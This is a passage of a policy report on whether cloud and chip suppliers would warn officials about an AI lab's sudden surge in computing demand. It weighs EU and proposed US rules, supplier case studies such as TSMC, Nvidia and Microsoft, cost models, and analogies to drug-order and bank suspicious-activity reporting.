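The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers better suited to advanced AI, but they apply to the companies that develop models. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model, which the Act calls its "provider", for technical documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model and demand access to its source code. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate serious risks across the EU, particularly after a warning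 from the Act's panel of independent experts.

Developers that refuse or give misleading answers risk fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests to AI developers that month.

A cloud company has to answer under these articles only if it develops a model itself. The Commission could ask Google about Gemini, for instance, but Article 91 wouldn't let it ask Google how many chips Anthropic rents. It would have to ask Anthropic. Developers must document the computing power used to train a model, so the Commission could learn about a large training run. They have to document less about research agents. The Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market, and lawyers disagree about how far it applies to a model that a lab uses only internally.

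Under EU competition law, the European Commission can require any business, including a cloud company, to provide information needed for an investigation. It can fine the business up to 1 percent of its worldwide revenue for a false or misleading answer. It can also study a whole sector if there are signs that competition isn't working properly. In 2024 the Commission questioned several large technology companies about AI, then sent further questions about the exclusive terms between Microsoft and OpenAI.

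Because the Stored Communications Act restricts only disclosures to American authorities, the European Commission might get billing records or telemetry from Amazon that the Commerce Department could not. But the Commission may use information collected under its competition powers only for the purpose of the request, so competition staff couldn't gather a lab's computing records for colleagues worried about safety.

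### Senator Warner's bills

US Senator Mark Warner has proposed duties that would apply even if no official suspected anything. The package of AI bills he presented on 21 July 2026 includes two that concern labs' models and the data centres that run them. The first, the Secure AI Act, would require developers of certain high-risk models to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access at least 21 days before putting them on the market, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding. An executive order from June already invites developers to submit models for voluntary cybersecurity tests.

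The developer would have to hand over the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and the software needed to run it. The NSA could advise on security problems but couldn't block the release. Developers that failed to provide access would face fines of at least $100,000 a day. The bill defines the models it covers by what they can do, a definition that wouldn't go out of date as quickly as a threshold based on computing power.

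But the bill's deadline depends on a commercial release. The lab in the example might use a powerful model on 180,000 chips for a year without selling access to it, and would have no duty to the NSA during that time. The bill would also put no duty on the cloud provider.

The second bill, the U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, would apply to companies that operate data centres with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts. That is enough to run about 18,000 H100 chips if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Every year the operator would have to report, among other things, the site's monthly electricity and water use and its peak power demand. States could choose to collect the reports themselves, and the federal government would publish them.

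The bill wouldn't require operators to report who their clients are or what they use the computing for. In the example, the lab moved chips from one use to another, so the site's electricity use might hardly have changed. A new building would be easier to spot, because its operator would have to estimate the first year's consumption at least 180 days before opening. But if an existing site's power use rose sharply in February 2027, the annual report wouldn't be due until 31 December 2028.

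The bill's rule on secrecy clauses would be more useful to someone drafting a law on computing power. The bill would make any contract term unenforceable to the extent that it prevented, delayed or penalised a required disclosure. Officials could also ask an electricity company to check an operator's figures, and no contract could require the company to get the operator's approval before replying. Operators that knowingly failed to report, or submitted false reports, would face penalties of up to $100,000 a day.

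Companies could still keep other information secret. For example, CoreWeave's promise not to disclose OpenAI's orders would remain valid, because the bill doesn't require anyone to report orders. Congress could copy the clause into a law that requires such reports, but Congress would also have to lift the ban in the Stored Communications Act.

The data-centre bill was introduced on 21 July, and the U.S. Senate's official record shows no later action. In late July, King & Spalding thought neither bill was likely to pass in its current form before the session ended, though the issues might return in 2027. Warner or another member would then have to reintroduce the bills.

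## How suppliers have acted when clients raised suspicion

A supplier that distrusts a client has to decide for itself what to do when no law requires a report and no authority has demanded one. Several chip and cloud companies have faced that decision since 2024, and enough is public to compare what each could see, who noticed the problem first, whom the company told and what it risked. Most of the cases involve chips or computing power reaching China, because export controls give officials and journalists a reason to look for such cases.

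### TSMC and the chip inside a Huawei product

The US government put the Chinese technology company Huawei on a trade-restriction list in 2019. TSMC, which makes most of Nvidia's chips, says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020. But in 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei product and found what looked like a TSMC chip. Citing unnamed sources, Freifeld (2024) reported in the Reuters article *TSMC told US of chip in Huawei product after TechInsights finding* that TechInsights told TSMC before publishing its findings, and that TSMC then notified the Commerce Department about two weeks before the news broke in October.

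According to TechSpot, Reuters later reported that Huawei had given its design to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which passed the design to TSMC to manufacture. Sophgo denied any link with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo.

TSMC had better evidence than a cloud provider normally gets, because a manufacturer needs a chip's design to make it. TSMC had also made Huawei's earlier Ascend 910 processor, which Sophgo's chip closely resembled, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. Its engineers could in principle have noticed the resemblance when the order arrived.

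Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly uncovers Huawei's plot to circumvent US export controls* relays a *Financial Times* report that TSMC alerted the US after a customer ordered a chip similar to Huawei's newer Ascend 910B. This account and the one involving TechInsights's warning could both be true if the warning led TSMC to recheck its customers' orders. Either way, TSMC caught the problem late, after it had made chips that ended up with Huawei.

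TSMC stood to lose much more than Sophgo's orders. US export rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, and the penalty could reach $1 billion or more, according to a Reuters estimate cited in Cao (2025), *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*. TSMC also lost business a few weeks after it reported, when the Commerce Department ordered it to stop shipping chips of seven nanometres or smaller, the kind that can run AI models, to Chinese customers (Nover, *The US tells TSMC to cut off China*).

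TSMC would probably have fared worse if it had stayed silent, because TechInsights was about to publish and the Commerce Department can reduce a penalty when a company voluntarily discloses a breach. TSMC was reporting a possible offence of its own as well as a client's. A cloud provider whose client has placed a large but legal order faces no penalty for it, so it lacks this incentive to report.

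### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a data-centre company in Singapore that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. It denies wrongdoing. The main official account is the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

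Nvidia had records all along of what it sold to Megaspeed, though it may not have known where the chips went. According to the departments, it stopped selling to Megaspeed only after investigators had asked for those records. But the departments published that account to answer critics of their own conduct, and they would have had little reason to acknowledge any earlier tip from Nvidia.

Nvidia's ban on Megaspeed may not have worked. Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, claimed that Megaspeed kept buying chips after the ban, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on a conservative news site. McGuire also asked whether the ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. The Commerce Department could have put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts certain sales by every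 supplier of US technology, but it had not done so by mid-November 2026. According to RedState, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed blacklisted for months.

Nvidia's general counsel also approached the Commerce Department's investigators in August 2025, saying a senior department official had given permission. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) takes this from a *New York Times* report based on unnamed officials. RedState adds that the investigators had declined to meet with Nvidia, and that the Justice Department later asked them to pause their work. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book", and no charges were public at the start of December 2026.

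It's unclear from the reporting whether Nvidia's lawyer wanted to help the investigators or protect the company. For other suppliers, the government's delay matters more than the lawyer's motive. About two years after opening an investigation, the government still hadn't blacklisted a company it suspected of breaking the law. A cloud provider with a vague worry about a lawful client might reasonably doubt that officials would do much with a warning.

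### Smuggled servers and the cap on Chinese customers

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, an employee and a contractor with illegally sending servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Two of the accused used a company in Southeast Asia as a front to order servers with Nvidia chips, according to the indictment as described in eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. The servers went through Taiwan to another company, which repackaged them for China, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which says it is cooperating.

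If the charges are true, some of the people best placed to notice the diversion were organising and hiding it, not just failing to report it. A duty to report would not have changed much, since the same people could have left the orders out or misdescribed them. Nvidia was one step further up the supply chain and would have seen orders from an established American server maker.

Other diversions were so small that a chip maker could hardly have seen them in its orders. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026) mentions an October report that used an exposed monitoring tool to link 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, enough to fill four eight-chip servers, to the state-owned company China Telecom. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, a US research group that traces illicit trade, lists restricted hardware that the group found in Chinese government procurement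 papers, including a contract for four older A100 chips.

Resellers have good reason to hide sales to China. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* reports that a B300 rack sold for about $2.8 million in China in October 2026, compared with about $600,000 elsewhere. The chip maker has already been paid its ordinary price, so the reseller keeps the markup.

In November the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had begun requiring its cloud customers to get at least 51 percent of their business from non-Chinese companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*, Nvidia's sales staff told customers about the requirement orally, and it applied worldwide but only to new contracts. TechRadar reports that the change came in the summer and that Nvidia has cut the number of Asian companies approved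 to buy its AI chips by more than half this year. Nvidia has not confirmed the requirement, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports*.

If the report is right, Nvidia changed its terms for a whole class of customers without accusing any of them. One provider in Singapore said that strict enforcement would "definitely hurt business". But the cap was loose. A cloud company with 100,000 H100s could still have rented 49,000 of them to Chinese clients, about 65 times the amount at which the US export rule of November 2026 requires a licence. It could also have taken on more Chinese clients by growing faster in other countries. Nvidia apparently put nothing in writing, so outsiders have no text to check its enforcement against.

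### Shenzhen University's cloud account

In August 2024 Reuters published a review of Chinese procurement documents. One showed that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips for an unspecified project (Reuters, in Taipei Times, 2024). The university bought the service through an intermediary, Yunda Technology. According to Verdict, Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations that had sought restricted US technology or cloud services in the previous year, and four of them named AWS.

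Renting these chips to the university was legal at the time (SiliconANGLE, 2024), and Amazon said AWS complied with all applicable US laws. AWS had no duty to report the account and little chance of noticing it. At AWS's list price of roughly $98 an hour for a server with eight H100s, $28,000 would have paid for about 12 days on one server. If Yunda held the account in its own name, AWS may not have known that the university was involved.

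In the university's purchase, as in the opening example, neither the client nor the supplier seems to have broken the law. The journalists found the purchase in documents the university had to publish, but a private US lab doesn't publish a tender when it wants more chips.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Microsoft's review of its work for Israel's Ministry of Defense is the best-documented case of a cloud company investigating its own client. In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) announced the results of a first review. Microsoft and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, and found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft added that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other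 companies' clouds.

On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft's terms forbid that use. Nine days later Microsoft opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, 50 days after the article, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services. He told employees that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the article. The evidence included figures on the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

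Microsoft relied on its own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages between staff, and did not open the ministry's files. A provider would hold similar records about a lab that rents its chips. But Microsoft found its evidence only after the *Guardian* had told it which unit and what kind of data to look for. Its first review had examined broader accusations. Smith also acknowledged that the newspaper's sources included people outside Microsoft who had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

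Some local staff may have known more than headquarters did. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports a claim that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had not been fully open with the parent company about how the ministry used its systems. The head of the subsidiary left after an investigation. Similarly, a supplier's account manager for a frontier lab could know why the lab wants more chips even if the executives who would have to contact an official do not.

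Microsoft told the client, its own employees and the public about its decision. The client was itself part of a government, so the case is weak evidence of whether Microsoft would report a private company to a government. Microsoft risked its contracts with the ministry, but protesting employees had been pressuring it, and Globes mentions concern about legal risks in Europe, where some of the data was stored. The ministry reportedly planned to move the data to a competing cloud. A lab that lost a supplier might likewise move its work to another supplier, if one had enough chips free.

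Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, describes several changes to how the company handles such concerns. Microsoft is revising the checks it makes before signing national-security contracts, clarifying how staff should pass concerns upwards, and reviewing its policies when a project changes or new information emerges. Employees can also report suspected misuse anonymously through an internal portal. These steps are meant to protect human rights, but a cloud company could adapt them so that an employee who noticed unusual demand from an AI lab would at least know whom to tell inside the company.

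### Microsoft, OpenAI and DeepSeek

In autumn 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people they suspected of links to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, which lets outside software use its models. The researchers told OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Improperly Obtained OpenAI Data* (2025) reported this in January, citing unnamed sources. Microsoft declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond.

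The suspicion was that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's answers to train its own models, a technique called distillation. OpenAI's terms forbid using its outputs to build competing models. OpenAI, rather than Microsoft, later took the matter to Congress. In a February 2026 memo to a House committee, it accused DeepSeek of continuing to use distillation to copy US labs' work (Taipei Times, 2026).

Judging by Bloomberg's account, Microsoft seems to have noticed the extraction on its own. Its security staff watch for unusual flows of data, but no comparable team is responsible for checking whether a client has ordered more chips than expected. Microsoft also had nothing to lose by warning OpenAI. The warning protected a large client, in which Microsoft owned a stake, from people who appeared to be misusing the client's service. Reporting OpenAI itself to an official would have been much riskier.

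### How the cases compare

| Case | What the supplier could see | Who noticed first | Whom the supplier told | What the supplier stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC and Huawei, 2024 | The design of the chip | TechInsights, or TSMC in a rival account | The Commerce Department | A fine of $1 billion or more, and Chinese orders |
| Nvidia and Megaspeed, 2024–2025 | Its own sales records | The Commerce Department | Investigators asked it for records | Sales to Megaspeed |
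| Super Micro, 2026 | Orders and shipments | Accused insiders allegedly knew from the start | It says it is cooperating with the authorities | Its reputation and possible penalties |
| Nvidia and China Telecom, 2026 | Very little | An outside report | Unknown | Very little |
| AWS and Shenzhen University, 2024 | A small account bought through an intermediary | Reuters | Unknown | About $28,000 in sales |
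| Microsoft and an Israeli military unit, 2025 | Storage use and business records | The *Guardian* | The client, employees and the public | Contracts with the ministry |
| Microsoft and DeepSeek, 2024 | Unusual extraction of data | Microsoft | OpenAI | Very little |

Outsiders found the problem first in five of the seven cases, or in four if the *Financial Times* was right about TSMC. TechInsights examined hardware, Reuters read procurement papers, the *Guardian* had sources, and the Commerce Department watched for diverted chips. In most of these cases the suppliers held some relevant information, but it was scattered among orders, designs and bills that their staff handled for other purposes.

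Suppliers that acted against a client usually did so after an outsider made a specific accusation or an investigator asked for records. TSMC and Microsoft also knew that the facts were public or soon would be, so they couldn't protect themselves by staying quiet. The amount of money at stake seems to have mattered less. TSMC reported even though it risked a very large fine, and AWS had almost nothing to lose from one small account but probably didn't know about it.

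Only TSMC is known to have told a government about a client's conduct before investigators asked, and TSMC itself faced a penalty. The other suppliers that acted mostly used commercial measures. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed and reportedly capped its customers' Chinese business, while Microsoft turned off services. A provider worried about a lab's sudden order would have similar options.

These seven cases are a poor sample because each became known through publicity. Problems that suppliers resolve quietly are less likely to make the news than ones they miss for years. Both warnings that suppliers reportedly volunteered, TSMC's to the Commerce Department and Microsoft's to OpenAI, became public only because unnamed sources talked to reporters. Suppliers may therefore notice problems first more often than these cases suggest, and may sometimes tell officials in confidence.

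The cases also differ from the opening example in ways that affect whether a supplier would report. Five involve Chinese buyers or users of restricted US technology, and six involve a suspected breach of law or contract. None involves a US lab that suddenly wanted more computing power for lawful work.

The nearest parallel in the public record is Anthropic's fast-growing demand for computing power from SpaceX, which supplied more. Anthropic disclosed the price to investors in its filings, but these would not show whether anyone at SpaceX had also spoken to an official.

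## The argument that suppliers would stay silent, premise by premise

The case for expecting suppliers to keep quiet about a lab's surge in demand has four premises:

1. The supplier notices the surge.
2. It thinks officials ought to know.
3. Reporting would cost it more than staying silent.
4. Nobody else tells the officials.

If all four premises are true, officials miss a warning that a supplier could have given them. They would also miss it if the supplier never noticed the surge or thought it harmless, so evidence that suppliers overlook surges doesn't make a report more likely. It does affect the remedy, because a supplier that overlooks a surge needs better measurements or training, while one that keeps quiet to protect its revenue needs different incentives.

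### Would a supplier notice, and would it care?

A cloud provider is very likely to notice a request to double a lab's capacity, but it could easily miss the lab moving existing chips to research agents. It may also prefer not to look. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) discusses lawyers, bankers and accountants who can be liable for their clients' fraud, and mentions the "head-in-the-sand" approach. A firm that has to act only once it suspects something has a reason to avoid becoming suspicious. A cloud provider has less reason to avoid learning more, because it has no duty to act on a worry about a lawful client. But its lawyers may still not want its files to contain a written explanation of the order if the lab later causes an accident.

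It is less certain that the supplier would think officials should know about the surge. Amazon and Microsoft each published a framework in February 2025 for testing whether their own most capable models have dangerous abilities, but the people who apply these frameworks have no obvious reason to look at clients' orders. The staff who handle the orders mainly want to know whether the lab can pay, and they would not normally have to consider whether to tell a government. Many surges would probably go unreported for this reason alone.

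### What a report would cost

Suppose an executive does think that officials might want to know. Leaving ethics aside, the supplier does better by reporting if:

p × F + G > q × S + r × E + b × L

The left side is the supplier's expected loss from staying silent and later being found out, plus any gain from reporting. The right side is its expected loss of sales and share value from reporting, plus the expected damages for breach. The table gives invented values for a large cloud company that owns part of the lab. The last column shows how much each value would have to change, with the others fixed, for reporting to become the better choice.

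| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value | What would reverse the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the supplier's silence comes out and hurts it | 5 percent | Above 22.5 percent |
| F | Cost to the supplier if it does | $2 billion | Above $9 billion |
| G | Gain from reporting | $100 million | Above $450 million |
| q | Chance that the lab takes future business elsewhere | 10 percent | Below 1.25 percent |
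| S | Profit on that business | $4 billion | Below $500 million |
| r | Chance that the report lowers the lab's value | 5 percent | Nothing, even zero |
| E | Fall in the value of the supplier's stake | $2 billion | Nothing, even zero |
| b | Chance that the lab wins a claim for breach | 5 percent | Nothing, even zero |
| L | Damages | $1 billion | Nothing, even zero |

For reporting: 0.05 × $2 billion + $100 million = $200 million

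Against reporting: 0.10 × $4 billion + 0.05 × $2 billion + 0.05 × $1 billion = $550 million

Staying silent leaves the supplier $350 million better off. F is what the supplier would lose through hearings, bad publicity and cancelled government contracts if people learned after an accident that it had kept quiet. It doesn't include a fine, because no law requires a report about this lab.

The risk of losing the client accounts for $400 million of the $550 million. The supplier would still prefer silence even if it sold all its shares in the lab. The example is not evidence about any real company, but it shows why a rule that only banned suppliers from owning stakes in labs might not lead to more reports.

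A general duty to report could achieve more by changing two values at once. If every supplier had to report, the lab would have little reason to punish any of them, and a safe harbour would protect suppliers from claims for breach. With q at 1 percent and b at zero, the costs of reporting fall to $140 million. The supplier would then do better by reporting, even without a bigger penalty or a higher chance of being caught.

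Fines on the scale of past export penalties would have much less effect on a supplier with a large stake in a lab. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to Huawei, which BIS called its largest stand-alone administrative penalty. Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $140 billion at a share price of $74, so a 16-cent fall would cost Amazon as much as Seagate's penalty. The Chinese telecoms company ZTE paid $1 billion in 2018, equivalent to a 53-cent fall.

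If Amazon thought a report had only a 1 percent chance of cutting Anthropic's share price by a tenth, its expected loss from reporting would be about $140 million. A 5 percent chance of a penalty like Seagate's would have an expected cost of $15 million. Seagate and ZTE were penalized for illegal sales, but a supplier that doesn't report a lawful order breaks no export rule.

### What a government can give or withhold

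The US government has more influence over suppliers than its fines suggest. Nvidia needs a licence to sell its advanced chips to China and many other countries. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it also needed one for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use, 15 times Seagate's penalty. The Commerce Department includes both BIS, which decides on licences, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to which a supplier might report a lab. Nvidia therefore has good reason to seem helpful to the department.

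Cloud companies want the government's business as well as its approval. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Defense Department contract worth up to $9 billion. They also need permits and grid connections for new data centres, though states and local utilities make many of those decisions. In the example, reporting would become the better choice if it earned the supplier goodwill worth more than $450 million.

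Goodwill is hard to count on, though. No rule guarantees a licence in return for a warning, and an official who offered one would invite accusations of favouritism. An administration that wants rapid AI development may not welcome the warning. A supplier can also have more money at stake with the lab than with the government. Even if Amazon won the whole Defense Department contract, the contract would be worth less than a tenth of the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon.

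Suppliers also have reason to fear an accident at the lab, but US courts seldom hold a company liable for failing to warn about what somebody else might do. California's supreme court made an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), ruling that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. A cloud provider has no comparable relationship with a lab, and an unexplained order for chips is not a threat to any particular person.

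Victims of a catastrophe might sue the provider anyway, and emails in which executives discussed whether to report the lab would be valuable evidence. An executive who foresaw this might call an official, or might avoid putting the discussion in writing. Fear of liability strengthens the case for reporting mainly when the supplier already has a record of its concern that it can't deny. The invented example would favour a report if the supplier thought an accident likely enough to put the chance of damaging exposure above 22.5 percent.

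### Gatekeepers and who pays them

A gatekeeper is a private party whose service a client needs and who can therefore detect, report or block the client's conduct. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they didn't commit but might have prevented. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes his four conditions for imposing this liability. The misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties must be unable to deter it. Gatekeepers must lack sufficient private reasons to prevent it. They must be able and willing to stop it reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoer wants or where else it could get the service. Legal rules must be able to make them detect it at reasonable cost.

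These are conditions for imposing a duty, but they also help explain why few suppliers would report a lawful lab without one. Suppliers mostly lack private reasons to report, as Kraakman's theory supposes. But they have no misconduct to prevent, and a lab with several cloud providers can get around any one of them. Detection is cheap if a provider only has to count a lab's chips, but finding out what the lab's agents are doing would be expensive and intrusive.

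Kraakman also distinguished gatekeepers by what they do. Whistleblowers alert the authorities, bouncers refuse to deal with suspect clients, and chaperones monitor and influence a client over a long relationship. Nvidia acted as a bouncer when it stopped selling to Megaspeed. A cloud provider with a ten-year contract is closer to a chaperone, since it can keep asking a lab about its plans. A whistleblower doesn't need the power to stop the client, so a supplier could still provide useful information about a lab that can rent chips elsewhere.

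A gatekeeper's honesty depends partly on who pays it, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows. Certain factories there had to hire private auditors every year to measure their pollution for the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 of these plants for two years. They randomly chose about half to join a new system, which required each plant to use a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, while other plants reported paying about 24,000 on average. Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the measurements on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

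Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from choosing better firms. The plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

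Duflo and colleagues changed the auditors' assignment, pay and supervision together, so they couldn't tell how much each change contributed. The auditors also had a clearer task than a cloud provider would, because they were paid to measure known pollutants against a legal limit and report the results. There is no legal limit on a lab's internal research, and a regulator could hardly assign labs to clouds at random. But the regulator could check a random sample of a provider's reports against electricity records and chip deliveries, as the study did by repeating auditors' measurements.

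*The Case for Financial Crime Bounty Hunters* proposes licensed private investigators who would search financial data for crime. It argues that existing forms of surveillance can't combine good incentives, access to data and protection of privacy. A similar investigator with access to suppliers' records wouldn't risk losing a customer by reporting a lab, but labs would have to trust another outsider with their plans.

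### The duty to report suspicious drug orders

US drug distributors must report much the same kind of unusual demand that a supplier would notice from a lab. A rule dating from 1971 requires them to tell the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) about suspicious orders for controlled drugs such as opioids. Suspicious orders include those that are unusually large or frequent and those that depart substantially from a normal pattern.

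The distributors' record is poor. In a 2017 settlement, McKesson, one of the three largest, admitted that it had failed to report orders it should have recognised as suspicious. The Justice Department said McKesson had processed more than 1.6 million orders in Colorado over about five years and reported 16 of them. McKesson had paid $13.25 million in 2008 to settle similar claims. In 2017 it paid $150 million, less than a tenth of one percent of its annual revenue.

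Masters Pharmaceutical, a smaller distributor, had a better detection system, which held unusual orders for review. But the DEA found that instead of reporting held orders, staff had released them without resolving the suspicion, or had reduced or deleted them. The agency revoked the company's registration, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2017. A cloud provider could similarly avoid reporting by asking a lab to split an order so that neither half looked unusual.

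Much larger penalties came later. In 2022 McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen finalised a settlement with states and local governments for up to $21 billion over 18 years, without admitting wrongdoing. By then, opioid overdoses had killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. An executive deciding in 2010 whether to report an order would have had little reason to expect a penalty of that size.

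In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the DEA had also failed to use its data well and had been slow to respond to the opioid crisis. Distributors had to report their sales of many opioids whether or not an order was suspicious, so the agency could have spotted many surges itself. A monthly report on labs' computing power would likewise achieve little if nobody in government had the time and skill to read it.

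Distributors broke a legal duty that cloud providers don't have, and the drugs they supplied were visibly killing people. They also had thousands of pharmacies as customers, so losing one would usually have cost them little. A cloud provider that depends on one lab has more to lose from a report. But senior executives would have to approve a lab's order for 100,000 chips, so it couldn't go unnoticed among 1.6 million others. A regulator could also check reports on a handful of labs far more thoroughly than reports on every pharmacy in the country.

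### Banks and the problem of too many reports

Banks report much more often. They generally have to tell FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime office, about transactions of $5,000 or more that they suspect involve a crime. Federal law protects banks from lawsuits over these reports, which removes most of their liability for breach. It also forbids them to tell the customer about the reports, which makes the customer less likely to leave. Banks that fail to report can face serious penalties. In 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures in its money-laundering controls.

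Banks and other financial companies filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2024, or about 12,870 a day, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* reports that the ten largest filers submitted about 45 percent of them. The total rose to 4.8 million the following year, according to *Where Dirty Money Stops*, a summary by the law firm OlarteMoure.

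More reports don't necessarily give officials more information. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, models a bank that sees an imperfect sign of money laundering and decides whether to report it. The government can fine the bank for failing to report a real crime, but not for reporting an innocent customer. If the fine is too high, the bank reports even transactions it hardly suspects, and officials can no longer tell which reports matter.

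The same calculation works for chip orders. Suppose that 2 percent of large orders deserve an official's attention, and that a supplier's judgement is right 90 percent of the time for both important and harmless orders. If it reports only orders that look important, the share that really are important is:

(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 15.5 percent

About one report in six or seven would be worth pursuing. If a heavy fine led the supplier to report every large order, that share would fall to 2 percent, the same as if an official had picked orders at random. Takáts suggests lowering fines and charging banks a small fee for each report, so that they have a reason not to report everything.

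His model fits US experience up to 2006, when fines and reports had risen but money-laundering prosecutions had fallen. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that reports had increased and their quality had fallen in most countries, but not in the Netherlands. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections of Italian banks led to more reports, and not only low-quality ones. A regulator may therefore get more useful reports by inspecting how suppliers decide whether to report than by raising the fine for a missed surge.

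FinCEN is now trying to reduce low-value reporting. In April 2026 it proposed a rule that would judge banks' controls more by how well they work than by whether banks follow every procedure, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Director's Congressional Testimony Signals a New Era for BSA/AML Compliance*.

The volume of reports would be a much smaller problem with labs. If ten suppliers each reported monthly on five labs, officials would receive 600 reports a year, fewer than financial companies file in two hours. Banks also file a simpler report on every cash transaction above $10,000, even when they suspect nothing. A monthly total of each lab's chips would resemble these cash reports. Customers evade the cash rule by splitting their deposits, but officials could fairly easily add up split orders from a few labs.

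Secrecy would protect a cloud provider less than it protects a bank, because a lab has so few suppliers to suspect. A safe harbour also needs careful limits. Tuch discusses a proposal to give gatekeepers immunity if they report their suspicions in good faith. He warns that broad immunity could give them less reason to keep checking the client. Narrow immunity could leave them worse off, because the report would show that they had seen warning signs. A safe harbour for cloud providers could avoid part of this problem by covering only the disclosure, not any later help the provider gave a lab in breaking the law.

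### Why several suppliers may all wait

If a report would benefit every supplier, each may leave it to another to take the risk, a problem game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that each of n suppliers gains v if anybody reports, and that a supplier that reports loses c, which is smaller than v. Suppose also that they decide separately and all follow the same strategy. Each is then equally willing to report or stay silent when every supplier's chance of staying silent is (c ÷ v)^(1 ÷ (n − 1)). The chance that nobody reports is (c ÷ v)^(n ÷ (n − 1)).

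If the cost of reporting is half the benefit, a single supplier would certainly report. With two suppliers, the chance that neither reports is 25 percent. With four, the chance that none reports is about 40 percent, so adding suppliers makes a report less likely even though more companies know about the surge. The model is also optimistic, because it assumes that each supplier would rather report than have no one report, which isn't true of the cloud company in the invented example.

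If a lab splits its order, the suppliers may stay silent because none of them has seen the surge. Tuch's earlier article, *Multiple Gatekeepers* (2010), argues that gatekeepers may depend on one another to deter fraud. In his later work, Tuch suggests encouraging gatekeepers to collaborate, because they may not suspect anything until they pool what they know. Competition law makes this risky for cloud companies, so Egan and Heim recommend that the US government publish guidance on what the companies may share.

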